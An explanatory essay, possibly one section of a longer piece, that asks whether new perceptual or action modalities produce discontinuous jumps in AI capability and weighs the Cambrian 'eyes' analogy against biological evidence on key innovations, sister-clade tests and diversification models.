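# Do new perceptual or action modalities cause discontinuous jumps in AI capability?

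## What does it mean for a new sense or a new way of acting to cause a jump?

A modality is a kind of input an AI system can take in or output it can produce, such as text, images, mouse clicks or motor commands. The first widely used language models took in text and produced text. Developers have since added pictures, sound, video, tools such as web search, control of a computer's screen, and robot bodies. Some researchers expect one of these additions to suddenly expand what AI can do. They often support this forecast with an analogy to evolution, saying that a burst of new kinds of animals followed after animals gained eyes. They usually mean the Cambrian explosion, which began about 540 million years ago and in which most major animal groups first appear in the fossil record.

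### The comparison with the Cambrian explosion

The best-known version comes from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose laboratory assembled ImageNet, a collection of 15 million images that helped start modern computer vision. Her 2024 TED talk, *With Spatial Intelligence, AI Will Understand The Real World*, describes ancient seas full of light in which nothing could see until trilobites appeared. In her account, sight began as the passive reception of light. Nervous systems then evolved to interpret it, interpretation led to action, and the whole process produced intelligence. Li wants machines to develop in the same way, from labelling pictures to acting on what they see. She calls the ability that links the two "spatial intelligence", which means working out where things are in three dimensions, predicting what will happen to them, and acting on the prediction. She closes by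 claiming that "the full potential of this digital Cambrian explosion" won't be reached until computers and robots have that ability (quoted from VoiceTube's transcript).

Li states the biological claim more firmly in some places than in others. Early in the talk she reports as a common opinion that sight ushered in the explosion, and near the end she asserts it outright. In an op-ed later that year, *Time to look beyond language models* (2024), she again states it without a hedge and says the process took 10 to 15 million years. Her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds* never mentions the Cambrian, and attributes to "many scientists" the more careful conjecture that a loop of perception and action drove the evolution of intelligence. The essay still makes the forecast about machines. Li expects "world models", systems that generate three-dimensional scenes and predict how those scenes respond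 to actions, to "unlock essential capabilities still largely absent from today's AI systems". She has a commercial stake in this as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, which builds such models. In July 2026 World Labs announced its purchase of SceniX, and *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discussed how simulation might lead to the next generation of robots.

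Gill Pratt had made the same comparison nine years before Li's talk. He had just run a contest for DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which robots had to turn valves, climb stairs and drive a car. In *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, Pratt (2015) called the theory that vision set off the Cambrian explosion one of the most "provocative" of many, and argued that technology was leading to a similar explosion in the variety and usefulness of robots. He based this argument on trends in computing power, batteries, data storage, wireless links and the like, rather than on a new sense. Two newer technologies would make these trends reinforce one another: "cloud robotics", in which robots pool their experience over the internet, and deep learning, which lets a robot apply that experience to situations it has not met. Hsu, in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*,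 quotes Pratt as saying it was "not clear" when the explosion would come.

The two versions of the argument are stronger together than either is alone. A new sense gives a system information that it could not get from more of its existing data. A new way of acting lets the system collect further data by trying things out, so each gain makes the next one easier. If machines share what they learn, a gain for one benefits all of them. On this account, a new modality would add a capability and also speed up all later progress.

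### What counts as a modality

Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021), in *What is Multimodality?*, examined the definitions of "modality" in use and found two main kinds, both faulty. The first defines modalities by the human senses. It puts a photograph and a printed sentence in the same modality because people see both, and it has no place for infrared images or the tracks on a DVD, which only machines can read. The second defines modalities by how a computer encodes the data, so the same picture saved as a PNG and as a JPEG would count as two modalities.

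Their own definition depends on the task. Two inputs (or two outputs) belong to different modalities if they reach the learning system in different representations, or if they consist of different basic units of information, with no one-to-one mapping between them. For example, a sentence in a text file and a screenshot of that sentence look the same to a person reading a screen. But a machine needs quite different programming to get the words out of the screenshot, so the two are different modalities for the task of reading the sentence.

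Parcalabescu and colleagues add the test that a new modality must contribute information that a larger but finite amount of the old kind of data cannot. If they are right, there is at least a reason to expect that adding sight does something that adding more text would not. Their test doesn't settle how much sight adds, because people have also written down a great deal of what they see.

Modalities can also be divided into perception and action. Perceptual modalities, such as vision and hearing, take in information, while action modalities let a model change the world outside it by running code, operating a screen or moving a robot arm.

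### How a picture or a movement becomes tokens

Adding vision to a language model is a smaller engineering change than the phrase "giving a model eyes" suggests. A language model works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. A program replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, and the model converts each number into a vector, a long row of numbers that it calculates with. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token in the list, then the program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

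Engineers commonly cut images into small squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 by 16, yields 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue component. A trained layer converts those values into a vector of the same length as the vectors for words, and adds a signal for the square's position. The model then processes the 196 picture vectors much as it would process a sentence of 196 tokens, though many systems run the squares through a separate vision network first. One drawback, according to Li, is that flattening the world into one- or two-dimensional sequences makes simple spatial tasks, such as counting the different chairs in a short video, needlessly hard.

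Motor commands go the other way, from tokens to movements. Suppose a robot's hand can move up to 5 centimetres forwards or backwards in one step. The designer divides that 10-centimetre range into 256 equal slots of about 0.4 millimetres and assigns a token to each. A movement 2 centimetres forward falls in slot 179, counting from zero. When the model outputs that slot's token, the robot's controller converts it back into a distance and drives the motors. An arm typically needs seven such numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper, so one small movement takes seven tokens. Some robot models skip the slots and use a second network to produce continuous movements.

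In each of these schemes, the design of the middle of the model can stay the same. The developer adds a converter at the input or output, then trains the whole model on examples that use it.

### Why tool use is a borderline case

Tools need even less. Suppose a user asks a model for 4,817 × 2,963. The developer has already told the model, in its input, that a calculator is available and how to format a request to it. The model outputs a line of text in that format, with the two numbers. Software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold, detects the line, pauses the model, does the multiplication, and inserts the result, 14,272,771, into the model's input as more text. The model then continues its answer.

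The model has taken in and produced only text, so it has gained no modality if we go by the type of data. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, supports this classification because it counts code as text and lists robotic actions separately. But if the calculator is replaced with a program that sends email or deletes files, the same sort of text has effects that closing the chat window can't undo. The robot arm also shows how hard it is to separate text output from physical action, since the model may produce only tokens, which other machinery turns into movement.

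A new modality can belong to the model or to the system, meaning the model together with its scaffold. Connecting a tool gives the system, rather than the model, a new way of acting on the world. Sight requires training on images, whereas a developer or customer can often connect a tool to a finished model without retraining it.

### Level jump, slope change and wider task range

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks that something can perform and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. Much confusion about jumps comes from conflating these two quantities. A philosophical account, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), proposes roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A modality affects whether a model can try at all. A model that receives only text cannot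 even try to describe a photograph, however much it has learned about the things in it.

An amateur runner's progress can illustrate the possible outcomes. Each year of training takes 10 seconds off her time for ten kilometres. One spring she buys better shoes and is immediately a minute faster, then goes on improving by 10 seconds a year. This is a level jump, a one-off gain over the earlier trend, and it equals 60 ÷ 10 = 6 years of ordinary progress.

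Suppose she hires a coach instead. Her time is the same on the first day, but from then on she improves by 20 seconds a year. This is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. It can happen with or without a level jump, and it is hard to notice in the early months.

Or suppose she learns to swim. Her task range widens because she can now enter races that were closed to her. Her ten-kilometre time and the rate at which it improves stay the same. A task range can therefore widen without a level jump or a slope change in any existing ability.

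Suppose the score on a fixed skill rises by *b* points a year until a modality arrives at time *T*. If the modality adds a level jump *J* and a slope change *d*, the score at a later time *t* exceeds the old trend by *J* + *d*(*t* − *T*), and the level jump equals *J*/*b* years of progress at the old rate. The formula tracks a skill that already existed, so it doesn't measure any increase in the range of tasks.

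Adding a new sense can look like a level jump even when the model is otherwise no better. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of which include a picture. A text-only model gets 60% of the other 80 right and none of the 20, for a total of 48. Its successor can see and gets half of the picture questions right, but does no better on the rest, so its total is 58. The ten-point gain appears only because the test includes pictures. On any task that requires sight, a model that gains sight will really jump from nothing, but knowing this is of little use to a forecaster.

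Biologists have a related idea called a key innovation, a new trait thought to have let a lineage live in new ways. Many biologists also require that the trait made the lineage's number of species grow faster, which is close to requiring a slope change as well as a wider task range.

In these terms, Li and Pratt mostly forecast a wider task range, followed by a slope change. Li's examples are jobs that she says AI cannot yet do properly, such as guiding robots in homes and hospitals. She expects the gains to come in stages, with creative tools first, robotics in the medium term, and the largest scientific uses later. The slope change would come from what she calls a "virtuous cycle" of seeing and doing, and Pratt uses the same phrase for what cloud robotics and deep learning would start.

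### What each side would have to show

Everyone can agree that a new modality widens the range of tasks a model can do, at least a little. The dispute is over whether it does anything more. Someone who predicts a general jump has to show that skills that do not depend on the modality rose above their earlier trend, or improved faster, after it arrived. They also have to rule out other causes, because developers rarely add sight to a model without changing anything else. The new version is usually also larger, or has had more or better training. Anyone who claims that gains feed on one another needs evidence of that feedback, for instance that practice in acting improved a model's reasoning about written problems.

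Sceptics need evidence too. A flat line proves little if the measurements are so few or so noisy that they could hide a real jump. An unchanged score on written problems isn't evidence against a wider task range, because those problems don't test the new tasks. A sceptic who denies that the ability to do the new tasks arrived suddenly would have to show that models did them badly at first and improved gradually.

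Forecasters need to know which outcome to expect because each causes a different error. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year, and a forecaster assumes it will continue to do so. If a new modality adds a level jump of 5 points, the forecast will be 5 points too low every year. If the modality raises the rate to 15 points a year, the forecast will be 5 points too low after one year and 15 after three. If the modality only widens the range of tasks, the forecast of the score may be exactly right, but the forecaster may still fail to foresee that AI systems will start filling in tax forms. People were looking for historical guidance on such questions when Pratt's article appeared. Hsu mentions AI researchers who were offering $50 to $500 for past examples of abrupt technological leaps.

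The wider task range is probably the most awkward outcome for safety testing. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and these typically commit a developer to particular precautions once a model reaches a set threshold. A level jump could carry a model past a threshold between two rounds of tests, which is a reason to leave a safety margin, while a slope change is a reason to test more often. But a threshold on a general score may not detect a new way of acting, and tests of a model in one set of conditions are a poor guide to what it can do in another. Developers also control those conditions only partly. Other companies build products on finished models and connect them to tools they choose. If a developer has released a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it cannot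 recall the model once someone connects it to a robot or a bank account.

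## Do key innovations speed up evolution?

People who compare a new AI modality with the origin of eyes assume that one new trait can set off a burst of evolution. Biologists have argued about this since the 1940s. They have tested it mainly on traits unconnected with the senses, such as the throat jaws of fish, the nectar tubes of flowers and the stings of wasps. A few traits seem to have sped up the formation of new species. In other cases the burst came tens of millions of years after the trait appeared, or happened in only some of the lineages that had it.

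### From new ways of living to faster diversification

The zoologist Alden Miller introduced the idea in 1949, describing "key adjustments in the morphological and physiological mechanism" that a major new group needs to arise (quoted in doc.surf's *key innovation*). The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote of adaptive zones, which are sets of related ways of living, such as grazing on open grassland. A lineage can enter a zone once it has the right traits. On this older view, a trait is important because of the way of living it makes possible.

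Later biologists wanted a definition based on something they could measure. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, and its diversification rate is the rate at which it gains species minus the rate at which it loses them. Many biologists began to call a trait a key innovation only if it raised that rate. Blaimer, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, say this newer definition is appealing because it makes testing simple. Both meanings are still used, and Ng and Smith, in *How traits shape trees*, describe "key innovation" as perhaps one of the most inconsistently applied terms in evolutionary biology.

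Ng and Smith count Heard and Hauser among the biologists who define key innovations by their effect on diversification. In 1995, Heard and Hauser sorted the proposed mechanisms into three classes. A trait may let a lineage invade a new adaptive zone. It may make the organisms that have it fitter, so that their clade replaces another. Or it may make populations more likely to specialise in how they feed or reproduce, so that one species splits into several more readily. These mechanisms should leave different traces. Replacement, for instance, could enlarge one clade without increasing the total number of species. Heard and Hauser therefore asked for both ecological evidence that the mechanism works and comparative evidence that lineages with the trait have diversified more. Few hypotheses at the time had either kind of evidence.

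Daniel Rabosky argued in 2017 that biologists should stop using diversification rates to identify key innovations. In his view, a key innovation lets a lineage deal with its environment in a fundamentally different way, and so increases the total diversification of the larger clade to which it belongs. Suppose a lake has 50 species of bottom-dwelling fish and no room on the bottom for more. One species evolves a way to feed in open water, and over a few million years its descendants become another 50 species. The innovation has doubled the number of species in the lake. But if the open-water fish multiplied no faster than the bottom-dwellers had when the bottom was empty, comparing the two groups' rates will show no difference. If the open water has room for only ten species, the open-water fish may even have the lower rate. Givnish (2015) likewise allows that a trait can take a lineage into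 a new zone and lower its diversification rate, yet still add to overall diversity.

Aryeh Miller, James Stroud and Jonathan Losos (2023) define key innovations as new features that make major ecological shifts easier. Miller and Stroud's study of lizards shows how to test that definition without counting species. Some lizards have sticky toepads that help them grip trunks and leaves. Miller and Stroud combined records of where lizards live with an evolutionary tree of 2,692 species, then estimated how often lineages had gained or lost toepads and moved into or out of trees. Lizards had moved into trees more than 100 times, mostly without pads. Pads tended to evolve in lineages already living in trees, which rarely lost them while they stayed there. Lineages without pads left the trees more often, and ground-dwelling lizards with pads moved into the trees at a high rate.

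Lizards first moved into the trees without toepads. Toepads seem to have made it easier to stay there, and to return after leaving. This is good evidence that toepads had an ecological effect, but it doesn't show whether lizards with toepads form new species any faster.

### Comparing sister clades

The simplest test of the rate definition compares sister clades, the two branches of one split. Both are the same age, so neither has had more time to accumulate species. Suppose the clade with a new trait has 90 species and its sister, which lacks the trait, has 10. Chance produces splits this uneven more often than most people would guess, so the difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

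If two clades start with one species each, and every living species is equally likely to be the next to divide, the first division gives a split of 2–1 or 1–2, each with probability 1/2. From 2–1, the next division gives 3–1 with probability 2/3 and 2–2 with probability 1/3. The same holds from 1–2 with the sides reversed, so 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 each have a total probability of 1/3. At every later step, the *n* − 1 possible splits of *n* species are also equally likely. An early lead tends to persist because the larger clade has more species that can divide.

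The chance that the clade with the trait has at least *r* of the *n* species is therefore (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1). For 90 of 100 species, this is 10/99, or about 0.10. The clade would need at least 96 of the 100 species for this chance to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

A recent study of clams shows how much the answer depends on which clades are compared. Many clams have siphons, tubes that let them breathe and feed while buried. Nigro, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Key Adaptive Trait Promotes Contrasting Modes of Diversification in a Bivalve Clade*, compared the venerids, a family with siphons, with the archiheterodonts, a similar-looking group without them. The archiheterodonts are older, at about 420 million years against 170 million, and more of their genera survived the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs, six against three. Yet today there are 745 species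 of venerids and only 397 of archiheterodonts. Nigro and colleagues conclude that siphons are a key trait. Their mechanism is plausible, because experiments have shown that predators eat fewer of the clams that live deeper in the sediment.

However, the comparison favours siphons, because the venerids are only the largest family in the archiheterodonts' sister clade. The whole sister clade has 3,659 living marine species by the counts that Nigro and colleagues use, so the formula gives 397/4,055, which is again about 0.10. Archiheterodonts also tend to have few young and often brood them, while most venerids release many larvae that drift widely. Nigro and colleagues accept that this difference was probably important too.

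Comparing one pair of clades can't separate a trait's effect from that of everything else that differs between them. A trait that evolved many times is easier to test, because each origin happened against a different background. If the trait makes no difference, the clade with the trait should be the larger one in about half the pairs. With eight pairs, the chance that the clade with the trait is larger in at least seven is (8 + 1)/256, or about 0.035. This counts only results in favour of the trait. A biologist who would also have reported that the trait slowed diversification has to double the figure to 0.07. Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) note in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* that this stricter test needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05. They credit the method to a 1988 study of insects, in which the plant-eating clade was larger in 11 of 13 pairs.

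According to the Brooklyn Botanic Garden, the biologist Scott Hodges found eight plant lineages with nectar spurs, hollow tubes on a flower that hold nectar at their base, and compared each with its nearest spurless relatives. In seven of the eight comparisons, the spurred lineage had formed species faster. Larkspurs and monkshoods have 350 species between them, against 37 in the nearest lineage without spurs. The formula for a single pair gives about 0.096 for this difference, which would be unremarkable on its own. Columbines have about 70 species and their nearest spurless relative is a single species, for which the formula gives 1/70, or 0.014.

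Hodges also had evidence of a mechanism. Hawkmoths pollinate a Sierra Nevada columbine with long, upright spurs. When Hodges and Michelle Fulton turned its flowers to face downwards, hawkmoths visited much less often. When they shortened the spurs by tying them with thread, the moths still fed, but their bodies were too far from the pollen to carry much of it away. A change in the length or angle of a spur can therefore stop two populations from exchanging pollen, a step towards becoming two species. This is Heard and Hauser's specialisation mechanism, and nectar spurs are one of the few cases with both kinds of evidence they asked for.

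The evidence for spurs has limits. *Floral KNOX Expression Supports Parallel Evolution of Nectar Spurs in Snapdragon Relatives* reports that they occur in 23 plant families, so eight pairs is a small sample. The paper also mentions that short-tongued and long-tongued visitors may come to the same spurred flower. Even so, spurs are still better supported than most key innovations.

Sister-clade comparisons can't be repeated for some of the most famous candidates, such as the flower and the vertebrate jaw, because each seems to have evolved only once. We also can't tell from a count of living species whether a trait made species form faster or die out less often. Ng and Smith point out that a trait can also become common without affecting diversification. For example, if lineages gain a trait four times as readily as they lose it, and species with and without it multiply at the same rate, about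 80% of species will have it in the long run.

### Reading a whole evolutionary tree

In 2007, biologists designed a more elaborate model, the binary-state speciation and extinction model (BiSSE), to separate these possibilities. It uses an evolutionary tree with dated branches and a record of which living species have the trait. The model has six rates: speciation and extinction rates for species with the trait, a separate pair for species without it, and rates for gaining and losing the trait. A computer searches for the values that make the observed tree most probable, then repeats the search with the two speciation rates forced to be equal. If the restricted version fits much worse, biologists conclude that the trait is associated with speciation.

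These methods let biologists say more about how a trait worked. Ng and Smith report a study of bromeliads, the pineapple family, that linked a form of photosynthesis suited to dry places with faster speciation, and water storage between the leaves with less extinction. They also report that many supposed key innovations turned out to be traits that lineages simply gain more easily than they lose.

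The throat jaws of wrasses and parrotfish show how such a model can mislead. These fish have a second set of jaws in the throat for crushing food, which in theory frees the mouth jaws to specialise in catching it. In parrotfish, the throat jaws have evolved further into a mill that grinds algae and coral. Alfaro, Brock and colleagues (2009), in *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification*, built a dated tree of 131 of the roughly 600 species. BiSSE estimated a speciation rate of 0.234 per lineage per million years for parrotfish and 0.059 for the others, so the mill appeared to make species form about four times as fast.

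Alfaro and colleagues then reran the model without two young genera, *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*. The rates were now 0.053 with the mill and 0.057 without it, so the whole effect had come from those two genera. Both are less than 10 million years old, whereas the living parrotfish go back about 28 million years. Alfaro and colleagues prefer to explain the burst by the bright colours of males in the two genera and the competition for mates that goes with them. Colour did fit the tree better than the mill, but the team tested it by marking only those two genera as colourful, so any other trait that only those genera share would have fitted just as well.

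Rabosky and Goldberg showed how general the problem is. They simulated the evolution of 400 traits on a published tree of the 87 living species of whales and dolphins, giving the traits no effect on speciation or extinction, and ran BiSSE on each. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 5% of the traits should have appeared to affect speciation. More than 77% did, and 58% passed a threshold of 0.001. Body size, a real trait, had a p-value of 0.02 on the same tree, which is weaker than most of the simulated results but would normally be enough to publish.

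On artificial trees of the same size, in which all lineages had the same speciation rate, the false positives fell to exactly 5%. The errors therefore came from the real tree, whose lineages had speciated at different rates. If species formed quickly in one part of a tree for any reason, BiSSE can attribute this only to the trait being tested, so a trait that happens to be common there will appear to be the cause. This explains the errors for traits that change rarely. Rabosky and Goldberg could not fully explain why traits that changed so often that they were scattered all over the tree also gave false positives.

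In *The nature and prevalence of diversification rate shifts*, Kopperud, Capobianco and colleagues (2026) found well-supported changes in diversification rate in all 26 of the large evolutionary trees they examined, which together represent more than 300,000 species of animals, plants and fungi. They counted 70 changes in mammals, 66 of them increases. If bursts are that common, some will coincide with a new trait by chance. Kopperud and colleagues warn against reading too much into the excess of increases, because their method almost never detected slowdowns in simulated trees. A clade may therefore look exceptionally fast when its relatives have actually slowed down.

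The usual fix is to include unmeasured causes in the model. Hidden-state models, known as HiSSE, assign each lineage an unobserved state, A or B, in addition to the trait, and each combination can have its own diversification rates. Biologists compare these models with ones in which rates depend only on the hidden state. A model that includes the trait must therefore fit better than one with a hidden factor alone, whereas in BiSSE it only had to fit better than a model in which all lineages speciate at the same rate. *In 'hot' pursuit*, a study of boas and pythons, reports that this greatly reduces false positives. *The Evolutionary Significance of Leaf Nodulation* uses the same design to test whether bacteria-filled nodules on leaves are linked to diversification. However, a single burst of diversification is still only one piece of evidence, and a hidden state doesn't identify the unmeasured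 cause.

### Four candidates in wasps, bees and ants

Blaimer and colleagues compared 30 such models on the group that contains wasps, bees, ants and sawflies. Their tree had 765 members from 94 families and went back about 280 million years, to plant-eating ancestors that resembled modern sawflies. They tested four possible key innovations: the parasitoid way of life, in which a larva grows up by feeding on a single host; the narrow waist that lets a wasp bend its body to sting or lay eggs; the stinger; and a later return to plant-eating, as when the ancestors of bees began to collect pollen.

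| Trait | First appeared (million years ago) | Does the best model link the trait to diversification? | Timing of any increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parasitoid life | About 234 | Yes, together with a hidden factor | No immediate increase |
| Narrow waist | About 226 | Yes, together with a hidden factor | No consistent sign of an increase when it appeared |
| Stinger | About 142 | No | An increase about 20 million years later, in a branch that excludes some stinging wasps |
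| Return to plant-eating | About 105, and several times since | Yes, together with a hidden factor | Increases among bees and gall-making wasps |

The return to plant-eating has the strongest evidence of speeding up diversification. Most bees diversified at about 0.154 per lineage per million years, compared with 0.055 for the rest of the tree, and one family of gall wasps reached 0.115. The trait also evolved more than once, so the result doesn't depend on a single burst. The match between the trait and faster diversification is still imperfect, because melittid bees also collect pollen but don't share the increase.

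Blaimer and colleagues found no increase in the rate of species formation when the parasitoid way of life began, even though about 70% of the group's described species are parasitoids. Their model included two hidden states, which represent unmeasured factors, and parasitoids diversified more slowly than other lineages in one state and faster in the other. The researchers suggest that there are so many parasitoid species partly because parasitoids have had so long to accumulate them, and because new kinds of hosts kept appearing.

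The result for the waist is harder to interpret. Blaimer and colleagues found marked increases only in lineages with a waist, and the lineages without one have few species today. But they also found signs that some of the waistless lineages had slowed down. Waisted wasps may have more species partly because sawflies and their relatives stagnated or died out, the kind of event that Kopperud and colleagues found hard to detect.

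A model in which the stinger made no difference performed best by a wide margin. Blaimer and colleagues do not take this as proof that stingers were unimportant. Some early-branching stinging wasps still lay eggs through the same organ, and later groups have a modified shaft that may make the sting more precise. They suggest that the stinger may have had an effect only after these changes were complete. This is reasonable, but it also shows how researchers can keep a hypothesis about a key innovation after it fails a test.

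### When the burst comes late

A macroevolutionary lag is a long delay between the origin of a trait or clade and its spread or diversification. The throat jaws of wrasses and their relatives are a good example. These fish arose about 57 million years ago with their modified jaws already in place, and Alfaro and colleagues found that they then diversified at a roughly steady rate. More than 40% of the species outside the parrotfish come from a burst about 30 million years later. Cichlids, another family with similar jaws, produced some 1,800 species in East Africa within the last 2.4 million years, also long after the jaws evolved.

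Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, finds that diversification lagged even after innovations that one would expect to give an immediate advantage, such as warm-bloodedness and the ability to house helpful bacteria inside the body. He also notes that some striking traits have never led to many species. Flamingos and anteaters are very unlike their ancestors, but there are only a handful of species of each. Wainwright and Price (2016) similarly argue that the effect of a change in how an animal's body works depends on how much it improves performance, how much it impairs other functions, and whether there are unused opportunities nearby. Diversification may come much later, for instance when a competitor disappears, or never.

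One of the three explanations Jablonski discusses for lags is that there was no real delay. Suppose a clade starts with one species and doubles every 10 million years. It has 32 species after 50 million years and 1,024 after 100 million. Its growth rate never changes, but someone collecting its fossils would see a long quiet period followed by a burst of new species. Gaps in the fossil record can create the same impression, and so can the extinction of early members, which are missing from trees of living species.

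Or the trait may have been incomplete. Many supposed key innovations consist of several changes that evolved one after another, and the most conspicuous change was not necessarily the last one needed. The stinger may be an example.

The remaining possibility is that the trait came before the environmental change needed for the lineage to diversify. That change may be the lineage's arrival in a region with no strong competitors, a mass extinction or a shift in climate. *A global perspective on adaptive radiation* cites the first four-limbed animals, which had been on land for some time before they evolved into many kinds of feeding specialist, and did so only once some of them had begun to eat plants. That example combines a new environment with a later change in the animals themselves, so it doesn't fit neatly under either explanation.

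Lags between a trait's origin and its effect on diversification make a negative result hard to interpret. A sister-clade test counts the species alive today, so it will find no effect if the trait still requires another change or better conditions. Supporters could excuse any failed hypothesis this way, so the claim is testable only if they specify what was missing. If it was a later modification, lineages that acquired it should have diversified and those that kept the older version should not have. If it was a suitable climate, several unrelated clades with the trait should have started to diversify rapidly at about the same time.

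A long gap between a trait and an evolutionary burst also weakens the case that the trait caused the burst, because the longer the gap, the more other changes occurred that could explain it. This is a serious objection to throat jaws as the main cause of today's variety of wrasses, though the jaws may have been necessary for it.

It is also hard to tell when a burst happened. In 2020 the biologists Louca and Pennell showed that any tree of living species fits infinitely many histories of changing speciation and extinction rates equally well. O'Meara and Beaulieu, in *Potential survival of some, but not all, diversification methods*, argue that the problem affects models in which all lineages share the same rates at any given moment and those rates change over time. Models that compare lineages with and without a trait should avoid it, provided each kind of lineage keeps constant rates. To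 show how little evidence about timing a tree can contain, they tried to predict the past diversification of conifers from viewers' ratings of *The Simpsons*. The ratings predicted it better than the number of flowering plants, which other researchers had proposed as a cause of the conifers' decline.

### Combinations of traits and circumstances

Single traits often fail to explain a burst, so the cause may be a combination. In *Confluence, synnovation, and depauperons in plant diversification*, Donoghue and Sanderson (2015) named two kinds. A "synnovation" is a series of new traits that together have an effect none has alone. A "confluence" is a combination of traits with outside circumstances, such as a change in climate or the arrival of another group of organisms.

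Depauperons are useful evidence because, if a burst needed a whole series of traits, some relatives should have most of the series but few species. Jablonski names mammals, the main branches of plants and some sea urchins as likely examples. Knowing the order in which the traits arose also helps. Donoghue (2016), in *Key innovations, convergence, and success*, describes how better evolutionary trees of plants have shown that changes once thought simultaneous happened at different times, which lets biologists ask which change the burst followed.

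The plant-eating wasps and bees look like a confluence. Most estimates put the origin of flowering plants between 130 and 180 million years ago, and their great expansion on land began about 100 million years ago. Wasps began to return to plant-eating about 105 million years ago, and bees followed later. An insect that could live on pollen would have gained little from that ability before there were many flowers. The dates fit this account but can't prove it, because much else was changing at the same time.

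A confluence of factors would also explain why the same trait has different effects in different places. *Evolutionary radiations in the species-rich mountain genus Saxifraga L* reports tests of two traits in saxifrages, a cushion-like shape and pores that secrete lime. Neither had a significant effect on speciation or extinction across the whole evolutionary tree. When the researchers looked only at the part of the tree where the traits are common, plants with either trait diversified substantially faster. They had a good reason to narrow the search, because another branch had diversified rapidly without the traits. Even so, biologists who can choose which part of a tree to test have more chances to find an effect.

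Direct tests of combinations of traits have so far given modest results. In 2025, *Interaction between floral rewards and floral symmetry shapes diversification dynamics* tested whether the shape of flowers and the rewards they offer pollinators affected diversification in a group of Amazonian trees. For each trait alone, the best model was one in which the trait had no effect. With both traits together, the best model was one in which diversification rates varied independently of them. It had 54% of the statistical support, compared with 33% for a model in which the traits affected diversification. In the separate test of rewards alone, the gap was no larger, with 54% for the best model and 39% for one in which rewards affected diversification, so the data don't show that combining the traits explained anything more.

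Testing combinations of traits also produces more false positives than testing single traits. Ten traits form 45 pairs, so even if no pair has any effect, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will pick out about two of them. Each pair occurs in fewer lineages than either trait alone, which leaves fewer independent cases to check. To show that a combination mattered, biologists need lineages that have each trait without the other. For events that happened once, such as the origin of flowers, those lineages may no longer exist.

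## Did new senses and new ways of moving set off bursts of evolution?

The evidence that eyes set off a burst of new animals is weaker than the evidence for nectar spurs, although eyes are the usual example when people compare AI with evolution. The best evidence that a new sense can have this effect comes from a family of African river fish that communicate with electric pulses. A change in perception seems to have sped up the formation of species in this family, but only among fish that could also vary the signals they sent.

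### The theory that vision caused the Cambrian explosion

The best-known version of the vision hypothesis is the zoologist Andrew Parker's "light switch theory", which he describes in *You can see it in their eyes*. Li's story of the trilobites closely resembles it. Until about 540 million years ago, Parker writes, animals were soft-bodied and none could form an image. Then a trilobite evolved image-forming eyes, followed by swimming ability and grasping limbs, and became the first active predator. Other animals responded by evolving shells, spines, warning colours and streamlined bodies. Parker argues that the trigger was vision rather than smell, hearing or touch because he thinks those senses developed gradually, whereas vision arrived at one precise moment.

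His evidence is the timing of the fossils. He dates the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit that preserves soft-bodied animals, to about 15 million years after the first eyes, which is a long delay if eyes set off the burst of evolution. The Chengjiang fossils from southwest China show a similar variety of animals, and he dates them to only five million years after the first eyes.

A review of Parker's book in *American Scientist* (2003) objects that trilobites appeared many millions of years after the Cambrian explosion began, when it was probably already slowing down. The oldest known fossil eyes, from trilobites and other arthropods, are about 521 million years old, which puts them nearly 20 million years after the start of the Cambrian. By then, animals had already started to search the sea floor in zigzags and vertical burrows, which are more complex feeding patterns than earlier trails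 show. Plotnick, Dornbos and Chen, in *Information landscapes and sensory ecology of the Cambrian Radiation*, also consider complex eyes too late to have started the explosion.

Fossils give only a minimum age for eyes, though, because soft tissue rarely survives. Wang and colleagues looked for indirect signs of long-distance sensing in more than 230 fossil trails from the Cambrian and the period before it. They simulated animals that steered by cues within a certain distance, and found that this distance was closely related to the geometry of the path. Applying this relationship to real looping trails, they estimated that sensing range had grown from millimetres to roughly ten centimetres or more before the Cambrian began. They attribute the longest ranges to vision, but a trail shows only how far away an animal could detect things, and body fossils from the time rarely preserve sense organs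 that could confirm that it used sight. If they are right, vision did come before the explosion, but Parker's trilobite was not the first animal to see.

Vision is also only one of many proposed causes. *The Cosmic Zoo* describes two classes of explanation. In one, rising oxygen made large, energetic animals possible. In the other, which the paper favours, animals evolved the genes needed to control the development of complex bodies. *The social origins of consciousness* describes an arms race that began when animals combined senses that work at a distance, such as image-forming eyes, with muscles that allowed faster movement. *Exploring abnormal Cambrian-aged trilobites in the Smithsonian collection* describes a combination of biological, ecological and environmental causes as likely. Causation may also have run the other way. Plotnick and colleagues argue that better senses are more useful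 in a more complicated environment, so a burst of new animals would itself have favoured better eyes.

Some genetic evidence supports Parker. *Phylostratigraphic profiles reveal a deep evolutionary history* concludes that the visual organs were the first sensory organs in the vertebrate head to become about as complex as they are today. This suggests that vision developed before elaborate smell or hearing in vertebrates, but it doesn't show that vision came before the other proposed causes of the explosion.

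Many groups also diversified without eyes. Image-forming eyes evolved in only about six of the 33 or so living phyla, the broadest groups of animals, and about a third of phyla have no specialised organ for detecting light. Parker can reply that a blind animal needed a shell as much as a sighted one did, since both were visible to predators. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to test, because if eyes sped up the evolution of blind animals too, comparing sighted and blind groups may show no difference.

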